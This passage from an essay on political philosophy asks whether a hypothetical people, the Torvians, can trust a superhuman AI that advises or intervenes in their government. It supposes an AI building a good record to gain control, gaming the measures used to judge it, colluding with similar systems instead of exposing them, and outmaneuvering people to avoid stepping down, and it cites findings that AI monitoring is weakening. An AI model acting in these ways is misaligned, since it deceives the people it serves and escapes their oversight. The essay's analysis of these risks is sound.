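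Placani doubts that people can establish even Raz's two conditions. The first is hard to apply when what counts as acting on the right reasons is vague. To apply the second, a Torvian would have to compare the value of good courts designed by an AI with the value of having designed worse ones at home, and the two may share no common scale. An AI could describe both options in perfect detail without making them any easier to compare.

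### Deferring to a good record

People who can't follow a source's reasoning can still check how often it has been right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should let an AI's answers settle what they believe. This question is narrower than Raz's because it concerns beliefs, not orders.

According to the track-record argument, which Lange takes from Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, you should adopt a source's answers outright if it is reliably better than you, because mixing in your own judgment will only make you wrong more often. Suppose the AI correctly answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about Torvia, a retired Torvian judge answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, with the AI right on 36 and the judge on 6. If the judge overrules the AI on a third of these, chosen more or less at random,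 she will correct 2 mistakes and introduce 12. She will then score 80, instead of the 90 she would have scored by adopting all the AI's answers.

The argument is weaker if she can tell when to disagree with the AI, for example because she knows that a witness in one case was lying to protect his son. Lange therefore prefers to treat an AI's answer as one strong reason among others. He worries that people will assume a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and that they will miss its mistakes because it shows no hesitation. A doctor who adopts a machine's diagnosis may also stop practicing the reasoning needed to catch an error.

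Lange lists four grounds for withholding deference:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

If none of these applies, the user should defer, which makes his position closer to complete deference than it first sounds. A superhuman AI would also have considered nearly all the evidence Torvians have, so the fourth ground would seldom help them. The first ground would help them, because ten years of being right about Torvian bread prices and court rulings does not show that an AI knows what Torvians will do when their government falls.

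### A record for something that happens once

Lange thinks that few current systems deserve this kind of deference, but that medical imaging systems come close. Thousands of patients have scans and doctors later learn who had cancer, so anyone can count a system's mistakes. Nobody can do the same for an AI that predicts whether Torvians will overthrow this general, because that will happen at most once.

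In place of the missing record, researchers could test the AI by giving it only documents written before 1978 and asking it to predict what would happen in Iran. They would have trouble making sure it had no later knowledge. Even if it predicted events correctly, that wouldn't show it could predict the effects of an intervention, which is what Torvians need to know.

Even if the AI had guided ten successful overthrows in other countries, that record would be weak evidence that it was right more than 80 percent of the time, which is how sure of a welcome Lorne had to be in the earlier calculation before invading under ordinary oppression. A system that was right about such cases exactly 80 percent of the time would still be right about ten in a row roughly one time in nine. Ten other peoples would also have had to take the risk first, and Torvia may differ from all of them.

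A long run of accurate small predictions is even weaker evidence of good aims. A swindler who wants to borrow a fortune may first repay several small loans on time. Similarly, if the AI wanted control of Torvia, it would have every reason to predict bread prices accurately.

Torvians might not be able to judge the result even afterwards. If the country prospered without the general, his brother might have removed him within a year anyway. If it fell apart, the AI could reply that a civil war had been coming and would have been worse. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes this point about Raz's theory, which requires subjects to compare life under an authority with life without it. A far more capable AI would change so much that it would be very difficult to make this comparison, and it could also influence the measures people used to judge it. If Torvians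 judged the AI by the number of prisoners and the price of bread, it could improve both and neglect whatever nobody was counting. They could look for better measures, but the AI would understand better than they did how any measure related to what they cared about.

Placani cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a very tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it before checking, because so much depends on its stability. Torvians might similarly believe the AI and still refuse to stake their country on it. But they can't check the AI before relying on it, as they could a ladder.

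### When people cannot follow their ruler

Rost argues that theories of government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He tests this on an imaginary AI with a limited constitutional role. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI and must periodically reauthorize it. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not come from bad intentions.

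Public reason is the idea, associated with John Rawls, that political power is legitimate only if its use rests on justifications that all reasonable citizens could accept. A two-hundred-page court judgment can meet this standard because a diligent reader could work through it. An AI's reasoning might fail it, since citizens can't accept or reject a justification they can't understand. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to read it, which better tools could fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access.

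The other problem concerns Pettit's requirement that people be able to contest the power over them. When an institution dominates people, the usual remedy is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost says neither step would end domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. He thinks both problems call for new political theory, not just better institutions.

Existing checks would also tend to fail together if applied to a vastly superior AI, because they would all weaken if the overseers couldn't tell good performance from bad. Today, one check can make up for another. For example, a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify before the legislature and can lose the job.

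One might object that Rost assumes his conclusion by defining the AI as beyond human understanding and then applying standards that require understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for central banks, courts and the European Union. This shows that the standards don't condemn everything, but not that a superhuman AI's reasons would be incomprehensible. Finding something out can take far more ability than checking it. If the AI added up every prison's kitchen orders and announced that the general held two thousand people, any Torvian with the receipts could repeat the sum. Rost's problem is serious where no such check is possible, which is the case for most of what an intervener needs to know, such as whether the upper valleys would accept a parliament five years from now.

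### Experts that nobody can check

The best defence of trusting the AI is that people already depend on experts they cannot check. A Torvian with pneumonia takes antibiotics without understanding how they kill bacteria. If trust required following the expert's reasoning, hardly anyone could reasonably take medicine or board an aircraft, so it would be unfair to apply that requirement to an AI.

This is right but incomplete, because the patient also relies on other people who can check the doctor's work. Other doctors would notice if the tablets did nothing, and the authorities can take away a bad doctor's license. Rost makes the same point about central banks, which legislators can supervise because their staff includes economists and they can see whether inflation is on target. So somebody capable and independent has to understand the AI, even if Torvians themselves do not.

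That somebody could be another AI. Rost examines a single system, but accepts that several with different objectives might check one another. Lorne's AI might publish its case for intervention, and Torvians who oppose the invasion could choose a second system to search it for mistakes. The farmer would not have to understand either machine. Jurors can often see a contradiction once a lawyer has pointed it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

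Having several AIs check one another helps less if their errors are correlated, as those of current models tend to be when predicting public opinion. If three AIs are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in one case in a thousand. If half of each system's errors come from a shared source, such as the ministry's newspaper, that rises to at least fifty in a thousand. Systems built in similar ways might also have similar aims, which would give them little reason to expose one another.

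Current methods of checking an AI's conduct are not good enough to settle the matter. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI's misbehavior are weakening. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. The monitor is typically another advanced AI, so a second system chosen by Torvians would face the same difficulty.

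### Advice or decisions

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac briefly interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to ask why a good enough AI should not replace voting. They favor using AI to help people understand what they collectively think. In their proposal, people write their views in their own words, and a language model prompts them to reflect, then summarizes where they agree and what still divides them. They compare this summary to a compass, which helps travelers find their way without prescribing a route.

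They oppose treating the summary as a decision, partly because they think a people has no single will to measure. One of their examples of this can be adapted to Torvia, where seven delegates rank three systems of government.

| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Parliament | Reformed council | Federation |
| Two | Reformed council | Federation | Parliament |
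| One | Federation | Reformed council | Parliament |

Parliament wins if only first choices count. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the reformed council wins by nine points to eight. An AI that knew every ranking would still have to choose how to count them. It could ask the delegates which method they preferred, but they might disagree about that too.

Revel and Pénigaud give three further reasons against binding use. First, everyone understands how votes are counted and knows that everyone else does too, whereas how a language model combines opinions is obscure. Second, nobody can hold the model to account, because it can produce a plausible justification for almost any result and has nothing at stake in the result. Third, people who believed a system was superintelligent might stop questioning it altogether: "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?"

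The second reason is partly about present models, since better ones might explain themselves honestly and consistently. The first is more durable, because a losing side has to be able to see that it lost fairly. If the AI reported that Torvians wanted a reformed council, the four delegates who had put parliament first would have to trust it. A ruler with such an AI could also silence opponents in the name of a popular will that the opponents themselves supposedly shared.

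In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep a program in an advisory role. It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but did not let the program determine the sentence. Because the developer kept the program's workings secret, judges had to be warned about its limitations. This arrangement depends on judges being able to form their own opinions, and Rost questions whether it would last if the machine were far more capable than they were. A legislature may keep giving a successful system more to do, and in an emergency people may let it exceed its mandate and approve afterwards. Even if the law still treated the system as an adviser, it would in effect be making the decisions if nobody ever dared to reject its advice.

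Even so, Torvians need much less trust to use information than to live with an intervention. If the AI publishes its count of prisoners along with the kitchen receipts, they can use the figure without knowing what the AI wants. The farmer can ignore it, her neighbors can argue about it, and the general stays in power unless enough of them act. If the AI instead removes the general, Torvians have to rely on its knowledge, aims and competence before they see the result.

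In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line for individual users between "consented guidance", where people authorize a system to help them pursue goals they have chosen, and "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals for them. One person can accept guidance without involving anybody else. But if the baker asks the AI to overthrow the general, his neighbor has to live with the consequences too, even if she didn't ask for it.

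It also matters whom the AI informs. If it reports only to Lorne's cabinet, Torvians can't examine or correct what it says about them, and they may not learn of it until aircraft arrive. Publishing everything would also be dangerous, because a record of a hundred thousand private conversations would give the general's police a list of suspects. Torvians would therefore have to trust the AI to keep secrets before they could safely tell it anything.

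An AI that acted would also have to stop. Rost compares it to the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. His fellow Romans expected him to go and could punish him if he stayed. Torvians would have no such power over an AI that could outmaneuver them, and its promise to leave would be another thing they could not check in advance.
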